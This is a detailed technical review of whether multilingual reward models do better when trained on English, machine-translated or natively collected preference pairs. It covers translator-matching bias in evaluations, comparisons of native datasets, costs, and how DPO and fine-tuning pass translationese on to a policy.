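If one system translates both answers in every pair, a reward model can't predict the labels just by distinguishing translated text from other text. But it still learns from any changes the translation made to the answers and to the differences between them. A developer can avoid this by training on the English originals and relying on the underlying multilingual language model to transfer what was learned to Korean or Spanish. A developer can also train on both versions together.

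### English pairs against their translations

Hong and colleagues trained some reward models on their 86,000 English pairs and others on translations of those pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. More than half of the labels came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. Hong and colleagues then tested the models on their own translations of RewardBench. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first for models trained on translations into the test language and then for models trained on English.

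| Test language | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 / 79.3 | 75.5 / 78.1 | 81.0 / 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 / 79.0 | 75.8 / 79.0 | 79.1 / 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 / 71.6 | 68.5 / 72.8 | 72.7 / 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 / 70.2 | 69.4 / 72.2 | 69.6 / 70.7 |

Among the 3-billion-parameter models, those trained on English comparisons scored higher than those trained on translated ones in every language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. Based on these results, Hong and colleagues call English a lingua franca for reward modeling. In the 7-billion-parameter results, which are in an appendix, the difference shrinks to between −0.9 and +1.1 points. Those results support the weaker conclusion that translating 86,000 pairs gained almost nothing. Hong and colleagues tested only one model of that size, so it isn't clear whether the gap closes for larger models in general.

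Most of the English lead comes from the Reasoning category, which covers code and mathematics. Averaged over the eight comparisons between 3B models, English training led by 11.7 points in Reasoning and by about 1.5 points in the other three categories. In Chinese, English training would have trailed with both models if Reasoning were excluded.

A reward model can also get a high Reasoning score without judging reasoning well. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in RewardBench's mathematics items, the chosen answer always gives its result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95 percent to 73. A LaTeX box looks the same in a Korean answer, so a model that had learned to favor it from English data could do well on the Korean items too. A model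 trained on translations would have had less chance to learn this preference if the translator damaged the formatting. Hong and colleagues didn't check for this preference.

### Chinese chat

English training did badly in one place. On Chinese chat items, it lost to training on Chinese translations by 14.0 points with Llama 3B and 11.1 with Qwen 3B. One might suppose that the English-trained models simply hadn't seen enough Chinese, but the appendix has the scores of all the other models on the same items:

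| Trained on | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.7 | 58.7 | 55.0 |
| Spanish translations | 61.2 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| Italian translations | 66.8 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| Korean translations | 68.4 | 70.1 | 73.5 |
| Chinese translations | 68.7 | 69.8 | 67.9 |

Models trained on Spanish, Italian or Korean translations also scored higher on Chinese chat than models trained on English, although none of those datasets contained Chinese. With Qwen 7B, they also scored higher than the model trained on Chinese. ArmoRM has the same weakness as the English-trained models, scoring 96.9 percent on English chat and 60.6 percent on Chinese.

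So the advantage comes from something the four translated datasets share. All four are in languages other than English and were translated by X-ALMA. One guess is that a model trained on machine translations learns to ignore awkward phrasing in any language, while a model trained on clean English penalizes it even when the more awkward answer is better. A reward model trained on comparisons written in Korean by Korean speakers would help test this. If that model also did well on Chinese chat, translation would have little to do with the result.

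Neither the 2024 preprint nor the version that Hong and colleagues published in 2025 names the system that translated the test. Preferred Networks later found that reward models can score higher on items from the translator that made their training data. If X-ALMA also translated the test, the models trained on translations mostly lost despite this advantage, so English training was better than the table suggests. If another system translated it, neither side had the advantage. A shared translator might partly explain why Chinese training won on Chinese chat, but it hardly explains why Korean training won there too.

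### The collapse explanation

Hong and colleagues argue that English training wins because it preserves the representations of the original language model, while training on other languages collapses them. To measure this, they took a passage from Belebele in five languages and recorded the model's last hidden state (the list of numbers it has computed by the end of the text) for each version. They stacked the five lists into a matrix and computed

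f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅),

where σ₁ to σ₅ are the singular values of the matrix, from largest to smallest. If the five hidden states are identical, f is 1. If they have the same length and point in completely different directions, f is 0.2. English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original model's value, and Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards 1. The shift was larger for Llama than for Qwen, and Llama also lost more accuracy from training on translations.

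However, the five texts in each matrix are versions of the same passage, so a high f means that the model represents a passage similarly in Korean and Italian. This could even help a reward model, which should judge content the same way in every language. It would be harmful if the representations of answers with different content also became similar, but f doesn't measure that.

The accuracy figures don't fit a general collapse very well either. Llama 3B trained on Chinese translations scored 52.6 percent on the Chinese Reasoning items, where guessing gives 50, but 86.6 percent on the English originals. A model that had lost its general ability to compare solutions should have scored poorly on both. Broken code and formulas in the Chinese training data would be a more natural explanation, because they could make the model worse at judging Chinese solutions without affecting its judgment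 of English ones as much.

The design also has a confound. All of the non-English training data was machine-translated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training in Korean from that of training on translated Korean. Hong and colleagues describe the problem as one of non-English reward modeling, but translation errors and weakened labels would also lower scores.

### Using the reward models to train a policy

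In a follow-up experiment, Hong and colleagues had English-trained and translation-trained reward models label answers that the policy had written in the target language, which is closer to how developers use reward models. They trained the policy on these labels with DPO, and GPT-4o compared its answers to 805 translated prompts with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Averaged over five runs, the English-trained reward model gave better results in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and the two tied in Chinese.

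The tie contrasts with the large deficit on Chinese chat. The candidate answers here weren't translations, so tolerance for translated text would have helped less. But the task was also easier, since the reward models only had to find the best and worst of four answers. In addition, no native speakers checked GPT-4o's verdicts.

The size of the improvement is less clear. Hong and colleagues report that English-trained reward models raised the win rate by an average of 9.5 percent over the four languages, and by at most 9.3 percentage points, in Spanish. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the 9.5 percent is probably a relative increase.

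*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found a similar advantage for English with DPO's implicit rewards. After one round of training, a reward that drew on the model's English preferences improved results in every language tested, by 3.2 to 5.5 percent. Rewards that relied on the model's ability in each language helped less where that ability was initially poor.

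### Summaries and mathematics

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) had already compared English training with a translated baseline in *Reuse Your Rewards*, using human ratings of summaries in six languages. They trained a reward model on the ratings in one language and had it pick the best of 64 summaries in another. For the baseline, they translated the rated summaries with Google Translate before training the reward model. The language model PaLM-2-L then compared each chosen summary with an unselected one from the same policy.

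Over all 30 pairs of languages, the average win rate was 58.8 percent with untranslated ratings and 57.5 percent with translated ones. The difference was larger when the ratings were originally in English, with averages of 64.7 percent untranslated and 58.7 percent translated. In German, the translated English ratings did harm, with a win rate of 47.9 percent, compared with 56.4 percent for the untranslated ones. For the other 25 pairs, the averages differed by about 0.4 points. Translating Russian ratings raised the average from 53.8 to 56.0 percent.

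*Reuse Your Rewards* suggests that a reward model trained in the target language picks up accidental preferences for particular words, which a policy writing in that language can exploit. A policy writing German is less likely to hit on words that an English-trained reward model happens to overvalue. In support, a formula based only on word counts predicted the reward models' scores better when they judged text in their own language, but only very slightly (R² of 0.65 against 0.63). The explanation also implies that translation should hurt with Russian ratings, and it didn't. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translation quality may have affected the comparison.

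Their data also probably makes translation look worse than preference pairs would, because people rated each summary as good or bad by itself. If translation makes every summary clumsier, the better summary in a pair can still be the better one, but a clumsy summary labeled "good" trains the reward model to treat clumsy text as good.

The closest study to a replication in more languages is about mathematics. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. They used NLLB to translate the English training data into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese. The reward models then chose among 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems that they had translated with Google Translate.

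Wang and colleagues report that training on all seven languages works best, but the differences are small for the six translated languages. Averaged over those languages and the three models that wrote the solutions, accuracy was 45.9 percent after training on the test language alone, 46.2 percent after training on English and 46.6 percent after training on all seven. Translation shouldn't much change whether a step is correct, so the penalty should be smaller here than for preferences about tone or style. The training and test data also came from different translators, which removes any advantage from training and testing on the same translator's output.

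### English and Japanese together

Preferred Networks made the same comparison with a much larger model in 2026. Yang describes training PLaMo, the company's 31-billion-parameter model, on English pairs released by NVIDIA, on Japanese translations of those pairs, and on both together. The company translated the pairs with its own model, plamo-translate, giving it each pair as a whole.

Training only on Japanese lowered accuracy on the English RewardBench-2 from 81.0 to 73.4 percent. On Japanese versions of the test it seemed to help, but only when plamo-translate had also translated the test. Averaged over three translators, the Japanese-only model was no better at Japanese than the English-only one. Training on both languages kept nearly all the English accuracy and raised the Japanese average above the English-only model's. The company trained its final model this way.

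The result for Japanese-only training agrees with what Hong and colleagues found for their 7B model. The gain from mixing is harder to interpret because the mixed data contains every pair in both languages, so the model trained on twice as many examples. A fair control would be to train on half of the pairs in English and the other half in Japanese, or to train on the English pairs twice. Yang reports that adding more preference datasets eventually lowered accuracy, so extra data doesn't always help, but this may not apply to a second copy of the same pairs.

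In one experiment, Wang and colleagues held the total amount of data fixed and spread the examples over more languages. Average accuracy rose up to five languages, then stopped rising. In another experiment, a mixture with 70 percent English did better than English alone. These results make it more likely that mixing languages is useful in itself, at least for mathematics. However, Wu and colleagues combined English and German ratings of summaries and found no noticeable improvement over English alone, even for German summaries. Their German ratings weren't translations of the English ones, so they added new information as well as a new language.

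### A match between training and test translators

Yang discovered the problem with single-translator tests by accident. Preferred Networks had three Japanese versions of RewardBench-2, translated by Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-235B and plamo-translate. It had also trained three reward models, each on English mixed with Japanese from one of these translators. Each model scored highest on the test from its own translator, which Yang calls self-translation bias. The model trained on Gemma's translations, for instance, scored 85.5 percent on the Gemma version and 72.1 percent on the plamo-translate version.

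Some of the 13.4-point gap may come from difficulty rather than bias, because the plamo-translate version might be harder for every model. Averaging the Gemma-trained model's gain from moving to the Gemma version with the plamo-trained model's gain from moving to the plamo-translate version removes this effect, since a harder version lowers one gain by as much as it raises the other. The blog post shows the second gain only in a chart, but it must be positive, because each model did best on its own translator's test. The average advantage of using the same translator for training and testing must therefore be more than 6.7 points. That is larger than any average gain or loss from English training in Hong and colleagues' experiments, so failing to control for the translator can easily reverse the result of a comparison.

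Preferred Networks' remedy is to average each model's accuracy over the three versions. Yang writes that no model then has an advantage from its translator, but this is true only among the three models that each match one version. Each of these models keeps a third of its advantage in the average, while a model trained on none of the translators' output gets no advantage. If the advantage for plamo-translate is around 6.7 points, it adds about 2.2 points to the average.

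The Japanese-only model benefited from the match and still didn't beat the English-only model, which strengthens that finding. The mixed model benefited too, so its lead over the English-only model in Japanese may be partly or wholly due to the match. Its 0.3-point lead over NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter model, which Yang already treats as noise, could easily become a deficit. A 5-point lead over the best open model would probably survive. Leaving out the plamo-translate version for every model would have been a better remedy, and Preferred Networks already had the scores to do it.

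### Why a style bonus can't explain it

According to Yang, the bias arises because a translator leaves a recognizable style on its output, and a reward model trained on this style rewards it again in the test. The blog post compares this to LLM judges that favor text in their own style. The comparison fails because such a judge usually chooses between its own text and text from another source, whereas all the answers in a translated test item come from the same translator.

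A reward model that gives a bonus for the familiar style therefore gives it to both answers, which leaves their order and the model's accuracy unchanged. The bonus can raise accuracy only if it is larger for the better answer to a prompt than for the worse one.

A more likely explanation is that the reward model scores quality more accurately in the kind of text it trained on. Its scores may contain random errors that are larger for unfamiliar wording. RewardBench-2 doesn't consist of simple pairs, but if it did, normally distributed errors about 1.8 times as large would be enough to lower accuracy from 85.5 to 72.1 percent, even with no bonus.

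There is good evidence that unfamiliar wording can have this effect. In *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues made the same kind of change to both answers in English RewardBench items. When a language model paraphrased the prompts and answers, a standard reward model lost 5.0 points of accuracy in Chat, 6.6 in Chat-Hard, 11.8 in Safety and 4.9 in Reasoning. A fixed penalty for odd wording would have lowered both answers' scores equally, so it would not have changed the rankings. Part of the loss may come from paraphrases that repaired the worse answer, but accuracy also fell after mechanical edits that preserve meaning, such as adding spaces around punctuation.

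Training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores can reduce the effect. Across all the changes tested, the loss of accuracy in Chat fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, although accuracy on the unchanged items also fell, from 93.6 to 90.5 percent. A developer could try the same training with several translations of each answer.

A more worrying explanation is that the translator, which saw both answers at once, may have polished the better one. A reward model could learn to recognize that polish from the training pairs and use it to pick the better answer in a test set from the same translator. Its accuracy would then rise even if it had become no better at judging Japanese.

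### Mixing translators within an item

An experiment could separate these explanations by mixing translators within a pair. A reward model trained on Gemma's translations would score each pair in four versions, with either Gemma or plamo-translate as the translator of each answer. The table shows roughly what accuracy to expect, using made-up numbers for a model that ranks 73 percent of the pairs correctly when plamo-translate translated both answers.

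| Translator of the chosen / rejected answer | If the model only adds a style bonus | If it only judges familiar text better |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma / Gemma | 73% | 82% |
| plamo / plamo | 73% | 73% |
| Gemma / plamo | 82% | 76% |
| plamo / Gemma | 62% | 76% |

The middle column assumes a quality gap of 1 and a bonus of 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The last column assumes independent errors in the two scores, with smaller errors for Gemma's text. A real model might well show both the bonus and the smaller errors. It would then do better on the Gemma-only pairs than on the plamo-only pairs, and its results on the two mixed versions would also differ. Native Japanese readers would have to rate the translations too, because Gemma's version of an answer might deserve a higher score for being a better translation.

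Preferred Networks could check whether the style reveals the label by having Gemma translate the test again, with each answer in a separate call. Separate calls can damage the items in other ways, so it would need to compare the model trained on Gemma's translations with models trained on other translators' output. If the first model's advantage disappeared on the new version, it had probably been relying on clues that Gemma introduced by translating the answers together.

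## Translated against natively collected preference data

Reward models trained on English pairs often do about as well as models trained on translations of those pairs. This doesn't show whether a developer would do better to ask Korean speakers which Korean answers they prefer. Testing that requires training on two sets of Korean pairs, one translated and one collected in Korean. Researchers have released several native datasets since 2025 and made a few such comparisons, but in each one the two sets differ in more than translation.

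### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If a reward model trained on preference pairs collected in Korea beats one trained on translated pairs, a developer would have to rule out other differences between the two datasets before blaming translation.

The translated and native sets should cover the same topics, because Korean users ask about things that rarely come up in English data. The same models should have written the answers in both sets, since newer models make different mistakes from older ones. The same labelers, or at least people recruited and instructed in the same way, should have chosen between the answers. The sets should also contain the same number of pairs.

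Finally, the test set should not be translated. Preferred Networks' reward models scored highest on test sets produced by the same translator as their training data, and a native dataset can never have that advantage. The fairest test uses prompts from Korean users and answers that models generated directly in Korean, because a deployed reward model has to score text like that.

### When the prompts explain the result

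The dataset in *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) shows how much topics can matter. It has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Most were written in Chinese, Arabic or Japanese, but the researchers translated about 170 from English collections. Nine language models answered the questions, and native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The researchers paired the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question to form the preference data.

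Guo and colleagues used DPO to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on public translations of two English datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, and on the Chinese and Japanese parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, a general-purpose dataset with labels from fluent speakers. GPT-4o then scored each model's answers to 150 held-out cultural questions per language. The table gives the average score out of 10 across the four models, with the approximate number of training pairs in parentheses.

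| Training data | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 3.84 | 3.46 |
| OpenOrca, translated | 5.11 (2,000) | 3.99 (2,100) | 3.25 (12,900) |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 5.35 (1,700) | 4.18 (2,000) | – |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, native | 5.03 (1,100) | – | 3.42 (200) |
| CARE, native | 5.75 (1,500) | 4.29 (600) | 3.68 (800) |

CARE, a native dataset, gave the best average in every language, but natural wording is probably not the main reason. HelpSteer3-Preference is also native, and in Chinese it did worse than translated UltraFeedback with three of the four models. On average it also did worse than no preference training.

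CARE's real advantage is probably that its training questions resemble the test questions, which come from the same collection. A pair about when people drink soup at a Chinese meal helps a model on this test, while one about debugging Python doesn't, even if a Chinese programmer wrote it.

A second experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of CARE pairs and varied only which cultures the questions were about. This raised the Chinese score from 4.69 to 4.87 and the Arabic score from 2.98 to 3.50. The Arabic gain of 0.52 is several times CARE's average lead of 0.11 over translated UltraFeedback. Translated UltraFeedback, which had three times as many pairs but no special focus on Arab culture, produced about three quarters of CARE's improvement in Arabic.

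The scoring would also have missed some of the harm that translation can do. GPT-4o rated how closely an answer matched a human reference, so a model could write stilted Chinese and still score well if it described the custom correctly. GPT-4o's scores correlated closely with those of native annotators (0.93), but both were mainly rating cultural content.

### M-Prometheus

The closest thing to a controlled comparison concerns LLM judges. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained judges on English data plus new data in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. They call the new data natively multilingual, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it rather than people. For each of 1,000 English scoring rubrics, the model wrote instructions in each language, then five answers per instruction, intended to range in quality from 1 to 5. Each preference pair consists of two of these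 answers, and its label assumes that the answer intended to be better is actually better.

To compare this with translation, Pombal and colleagues trained several versions of a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them used the GPT-4-generated English training data of an earlier judge, Prometheus 2. One version added French, Portuguese and Chinese translations of that data, made by Tower-v2, a strong translation model. Another added Claude's data in the same three languages. Each addition had 10,000 pairwise comparisons and 10,000 single-answer ratings per language.

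| Added to the English data | MM-Eval (%) | M-RewardBench (%) | RewardBench (%) | Literary translation (τ) | Best of 30 (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 0.28 | 61.4 |
| Translations, 3 languages | 62.8 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 0.22 | 66.5 |
| Claude's data, 3 languages | 64.8 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 0.32 | 68.7 |
| Claude's data, 5 languages | 66.2 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 0.34 | 66.1 |

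MM-Eval tests judges in up to 18 languages, and most of its items come from native speakers. The literary column gives the rank correlation between the judge's scores and human scores for translated book excerpts. For the last column, the judge picked the best of 30 answers that a small Qwen model wrote in French, Chinese or Hindi. Llama 3.3 70B compared these picks with reference answers from a much larger Qwen model, and Pombal and colleagues converted the ratings into an expected win rate over the small model's ordinary answers.

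Pombal and colleagues conclude that native data is crucial. With three languages, Claude's data beat the translations on four of the five measures, but on MM-Eval it beat English data alone by only 0.2 points. In the best-of-30 test, the translations added 5.1 points and Claude's data added 7.3, so the translations provided about 70 percent of the benefit. With 500 prompts in each of three languages, the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

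Translated data won only on M-RewardBench, which is itself a translated test. Pombal and colleagues suspect that translated training data looked useful in earlier work because the judge was tested only on translated data. That may be true of the earlier work, but here the translations did not raise the M-RewardBench score above that of English data alone. They came out ahead because Claude's data lowered the score.

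The detailed results in the appendix make it doubtful that translationese caused the gap on MM-Eval. On average across the languages in each category, the judge trained on Claude's native data led by about 20 points in Safety, while the judge trained on translations led by about 7 points in Chat, 4 in Linguistics and 3 in Reasoning. The native data's overall lead therefore depends entirely on Safety.

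MM-Eval's Safety items are in languages such as Korean, Arabic and English, but none are in French, Portuguese or Chinese, the three languages of the added data. On the English items, the judge trained on Claude's data scored 81.5 percent, compared with 69.6 for the judge trained on translations and 68.5 for the one trained on English data alone. The translations hadn't lowered the score, so something in Claude's data had raised it, and the same thing probably helped in Korean and Arabic. Perhaps Claude wrote more instructive examples of unsafe answers than GPT-4 had.

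Of the three added languages, MM-Eval covers only French and Chinese, and the translated data often did better on those two. It led by 12.5 points in French Reasoning, 3.3 in Chinese Reasoning and 7.3 in Chinese Chat, and trailed by 2.2 in French Chat. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training on natural French makes a judge better at assessing French.

The topics also differed. One example from Claude's data is a Portuguese request for advice on managing industrial waste in a textile factory under Portugal's current environmental rules. GPT-4's English data is very unlikely to contain that request, and a translator wouldn't add it. Such prompts give a developer in Lisbon a good reason to generate data in Portuguese, but the benefit comes from their topics rather than their wording.

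A better control would have been for Claude to write the instructions and answers in English for the same rubrics and for Tower-v2 to translate them, because both additions would then have had the same author. Greek and Hindi, where translation might have done more damage, had no translated counterpart.

### Human preferences in fifteen languages

Two larger datasets contain choices made by people. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* has a multilingual part. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present Meta's Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Together with CARE, the two cover 15 languages other than English.

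| Dataset | Languages besides English | Size | Who labeled | Translated data trained on equal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese | 3,490 questions, 31,700 answers | 9 native speakers, with 9 more checking a sample | No (topics, answers and labelers differed) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 13, including Chinese, Korean, Polish and Indonesian | 8,063 pairs | Fluent speakers, 3 to 5 per pair | None |
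| Community Alignment | French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | About 154,000 choices among four answers | Annotators from France, Italy, Brazil and India | None |

The prompts in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference come from ChatGPT conversations that users had before April 2023 and later shared. Models generated the answers. About 30 percent of the pairs are in Chinese and only 2 percent, or roughly 170 pairs, are in Indonesian, so one could hardly train an Indonesian reward model on this dataset alone.

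NVIDIA trained one reward model on the multilingual part and another on the English parts, which are four times as large, and tested both in English. The multilingual model scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4 percent against 79.9) and lower on JudgeBench (69.4 against 73.7). These results don't show how well the models judge Korean, and since NVIDIA trained no model on translated pairs, they also can't show whether native data is better than translated data.

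The RM-Bench result shows how easily someone could misread a comparison with translated English data. Much of the difference between the two models comes from how they treat long answers. When the test made the wrong answer longer and left the right one short, the English-trained model's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 59.8 percent, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7 to 78.3 percent. If NVIDIA had translated its English pairs into Korean, the preference for length would probably have carried over. A native Korean dataset might then have done better because its labels didn't favor long answers, even if the translations were flawless.

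The annotators may have contributed to this. Scale AI recruited those for the English parts, and another company, Translated, recruited those for the multilingual part. The English annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while the multilingual annotators more often called an answer only slightly better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Either difference would also affect a comparison between the multilingual pairs and translations of the English ones.

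Community Alignment is large enough for a serious experiment on translation, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who created it, haven't run one. Their training experiments tested whether models can learn the varied preferences of different people, using a separate, existing dataset that is 99 percent English and was labeled by GPT-4o.

Their results still matter for comparing the two kinds of data fairly. They showed 60 prompts with four answers each to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using professional translations where needed. People within every country differed widely in whether they preferred, for example, religious or secular advice. Labels from a few dozen French people could therefore differ from translated American labels because of who took part rather than because of translation.

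Native speakers can only express preferences among the answers they are shown. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values, averaged over 21 models. Asking a single model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 percent. If all four answers in Hindi give the same secular advice, it matters little that the person choosing among them lives in India. Community Alignment uses the method that asks for diverse values, which makes it more informative about local preferences than a native dataset with answers sampled in the usual way.

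### A fair test with existing data

Researchers could use Community Alignment to meet all the conditions without hiring anyone. They could take the French choices, back-translate the prompts and answers through English, and keep the original labels. They could then train one reward model on the original French and another on the back-translated version, and test both on held-out French choices.

The two training sets would have the same topics, authors, labelers and number of pairs, so a difference in accuracy would come from changes that translation made to the text, including any that reversed a label. Back-translation would probably do more damage than a single translation, so a small difference would be more informative than a large one. It would suggest that translation itself does little harm in French, and that a developer should worry more about topics and labelers.

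Researchers would have to repeat the experiment in Hindi, where translators and models are both likely to be weaker. The experiment would also leave out one advantage of native data, which is that French labelers can have different preferences from American ones. Researchers could measure that separately by asking French speakers to relabel translated English pairs.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared native and translated preference pairs on these terms in French or in any Indic, Southeast Asian or smaller European language. Part of the reason may be that other researchers can't get existing pairs to relabel or retranslate. In November 2025, Pokharel and colleagues wrote that several multilingual preference datasets from earlier papers, including those of Dang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, had not been released.

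### What developers say they do

Developers' reports describe several approaches, often within a single model. The most direct use of translation appears in *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), the technical report on a family of Hebrew language models. The developers took nearly 300,000 preference pairs that another project had assembled for Llama 3.1, translated about 150,000 of them into Hebrew with their own 24-billion-parameter base model, and then trained with DPO on an even mix of Hebrew and English.

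The developers also added a few thousand pairs, with artificially created bad answers, to correct problems they had seen in testing. For instance, if a web search returned a long result in another language, the model would go on answering in that language. Translated chat pairs are unlikely to teach a model to avoid this, because each is in a single language.

*Tower+* (2025), on models for translation and general chat, describes a different way of collecting preference data. Several open models answer some of the prompts. The model being trained writes new answers to the prompts from UltraFeedback, so the original English answers aren't needed. For translation tasks, professional linguists correct the output of an earlier Tower model or choose between two translations, and an automatic metric supplies the remaining translation preferences.

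Experts' corrections have been used as preference data since at least 2024, when, as *Tower+* notes, the Llama 3 technical report described using edits of a model's answers for tasks other than translation. This approach could suit smaller languages. A Hebrew speaker who rewrites a stilted answer produces both a native chosen answer and a preference label, though the rewrite may keep some of the original's structure, as post-edited translations do.

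Academic work still relies on translation even when better translators are available. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), a paper on a new training method, takes 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and has OpenAI's gpt-5-chat translate them into each target language. It sets aside a tenth of the pairs for testing, so the same model translated the training and test data. This is reasonable for comparing training methods on the same pairs, since every method has the same advantage, but it wouldn't be a fair way to compare translated data with native data.

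### Cost and coverage

Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If we guess that each choice between two answers takes five minutes, 20,000 choices would take about 1,670 hours and cost between $47,000 and $150,000 in pay. Having three people judge each pair, the minimum NVIDIA used, would triple both the hours and the pay.

Translating preference data costs far less than collecting it natively. In the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation and two answers come to about 4,400 characters per pair. Translating 20,000 pairs of that length would cost about $1,800, assuming a price of $20 per million characters. A developer can also translate the same pairs into twenty more languages without finding annotators for any of them.

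The measured gains from this extra spending are modest. CARE scored 0.40 points out of 10 higher than translated UltraFeedback in Chinese and 0.11 higher in Arabic. Claude's data scored 2.0 points higher than translations on MM-Eval but 1.4 lower on M-RewardBench, and it required no human annotators, so these results are little evidence of how much human labels help. Differences in topic or author could explain the gain in every case.

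These figures probably understate the value of native data for some purposes. In none of the tests did native readers judge whether the trained models sounded natural, which is where I would most expect translated pairs to do harm. The results also come mostly from languages with good translation systems. None of the three human datasets includes Swahili, Zulu or Khmer, so those languages have no native data to compare with translated data, although translation is also likely to be worse there.

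A developer can combine translated and native data. In CARE, a quarter of the Chinese pairs, fewer than 400, improved some models' answers to cultural questions. A few hundred native pairs on subjects missing from the English data may therefore help more than thousands of native pairs about Python. A native test set is also much cheaper than a training set. Under the same assumptions, three judgments on each of 1,000 native pairs would cost between $7,000 and $22,500, and would let the developer check how well a reward model trained on translations scores untranslated answers.

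## What a model learns from translated preference pairs

A native test set measures how well a reward model scores natural answers, but it doesn't measure how natural the policy's own writing sounds to users. Whether translated data makes a policy's Korean or Norwegian sound stilted depends on the training method as well as the data, because only some methods train the policy to reproduce translated sentences.

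### How a stilted phrase reaches the policy

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on translated answers and found this Norwegian wording in its output: *Først arrangert i 1956, er Eurovision Song Contest*. It sounds almost ungrammatical in Norwegian, although the same structure is ordinary in English, as in "First held in 1956, the Eurovision Song Contest is an annual music competition."

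Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of answers. Its loss, −log π_θ(y | x), is a sum over all the tokens in the answer, so it doesn't separate content from wording. If a translated answer has a stilted opening and a correct date, training makes both more probable.

A one-parameter model shows how other methods differ. Suppose the policy opens an answer this way with probability p = σ(θ), and training can change only θ. Fine-tuning on a translated answer with this opening raises θ by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The increase is largest when the policy rarely uses the opening, as one would expect of a model that learned from native text.

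DPO changes the parameters in the direction

β σ(−m) [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)],

where m is the current difference between the two implicit rewards, and ∇ gives the direction in which a log probability rises fastest. If both translated answers have the opening, the bracket is (1 − p) − (1 − p), or zero. If only the chosen answer has it, the bracket is (1 − p) + p, or 1.

In on-policy training, such as RLOO, a judge or reward model scores answers the policy has just written. If answers with the opening score r₁ on average and the others score r₀, the average push toward the opening is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

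| Training | Push when p = 1% | Push when p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on an answer with the opening | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| DPO, opening in both answers | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, opening only in the chosen answer | 1 | 1 |
| On-policy, judge indifferent to the opening | 0 | 0 |
| On-policy, judge scores it one point higher | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The table shows how each method's push changes with p, but the sizes aren't comparable between methods, which use different scales and learning rates (the DPO rows also leave out the factor β σ(−m)). On-policy training barely moves a policy toward phrases it seldom produces, even if the judge scores them highly. This gives partial protection if judges favor machine-translated text, but each push raises p slightly, which makes the next push a little stronger.

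Translated text can still enter on-policy training in the prompts, or as a reference answer given to the judge as a hint. The policy doesn't learn to write either, although a stilted prompt might lead to a stilted answer.

### The DPO step is still an argument

The cancellation in the DPO formula needn't be exact in a real language model, because the probability of a phrase depends on everything before it. Raising that probability in one answer may not fully offset lowering it in the other. The answers may also contain different amounts of translationese, and the difference doesn't cancel. Even perfect cancellation would leave the policy as likely to produce translationese as it was before. The phrase a native speaker would have used may appear in neither answer, in which case DPO has no example of it to reward.

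DPO can also lower the probability of both answers, since its loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) reports both this effect and a drop in output quality in a translation model trained with plain DPO on preferences between translations. The lost probability goes to other texts. With translated pairs, some of those texts might be more natural, but the loss doesn't favor them.

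Developers often guard against this by adding a likelihood term, which raises the probability of the chosen answer. If the chosen answer is a translation, this term amounts to fine-tuning on translated text, and the cancellation argument no longer applies to the whole loss.

A direct test would train a model on translated pairs with DPO alone and ask native speakers whether its writing had become less natural. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest evidence is in *Language Chain in Alignment*, which measured the probability Llama-3-8B assigned to translated chosen answers that weren't in its training data. These probabilities were about the same after fine-tuning combined with DPO as after fine-tuning alone, but the gap between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers had grown. DPO had apparently improved the ranking without making the translated answers more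 likely. This is only weak support for the cancellation argument, because the probability of a whole answer can stay level while a stilted phrase inside it becomes more probable.

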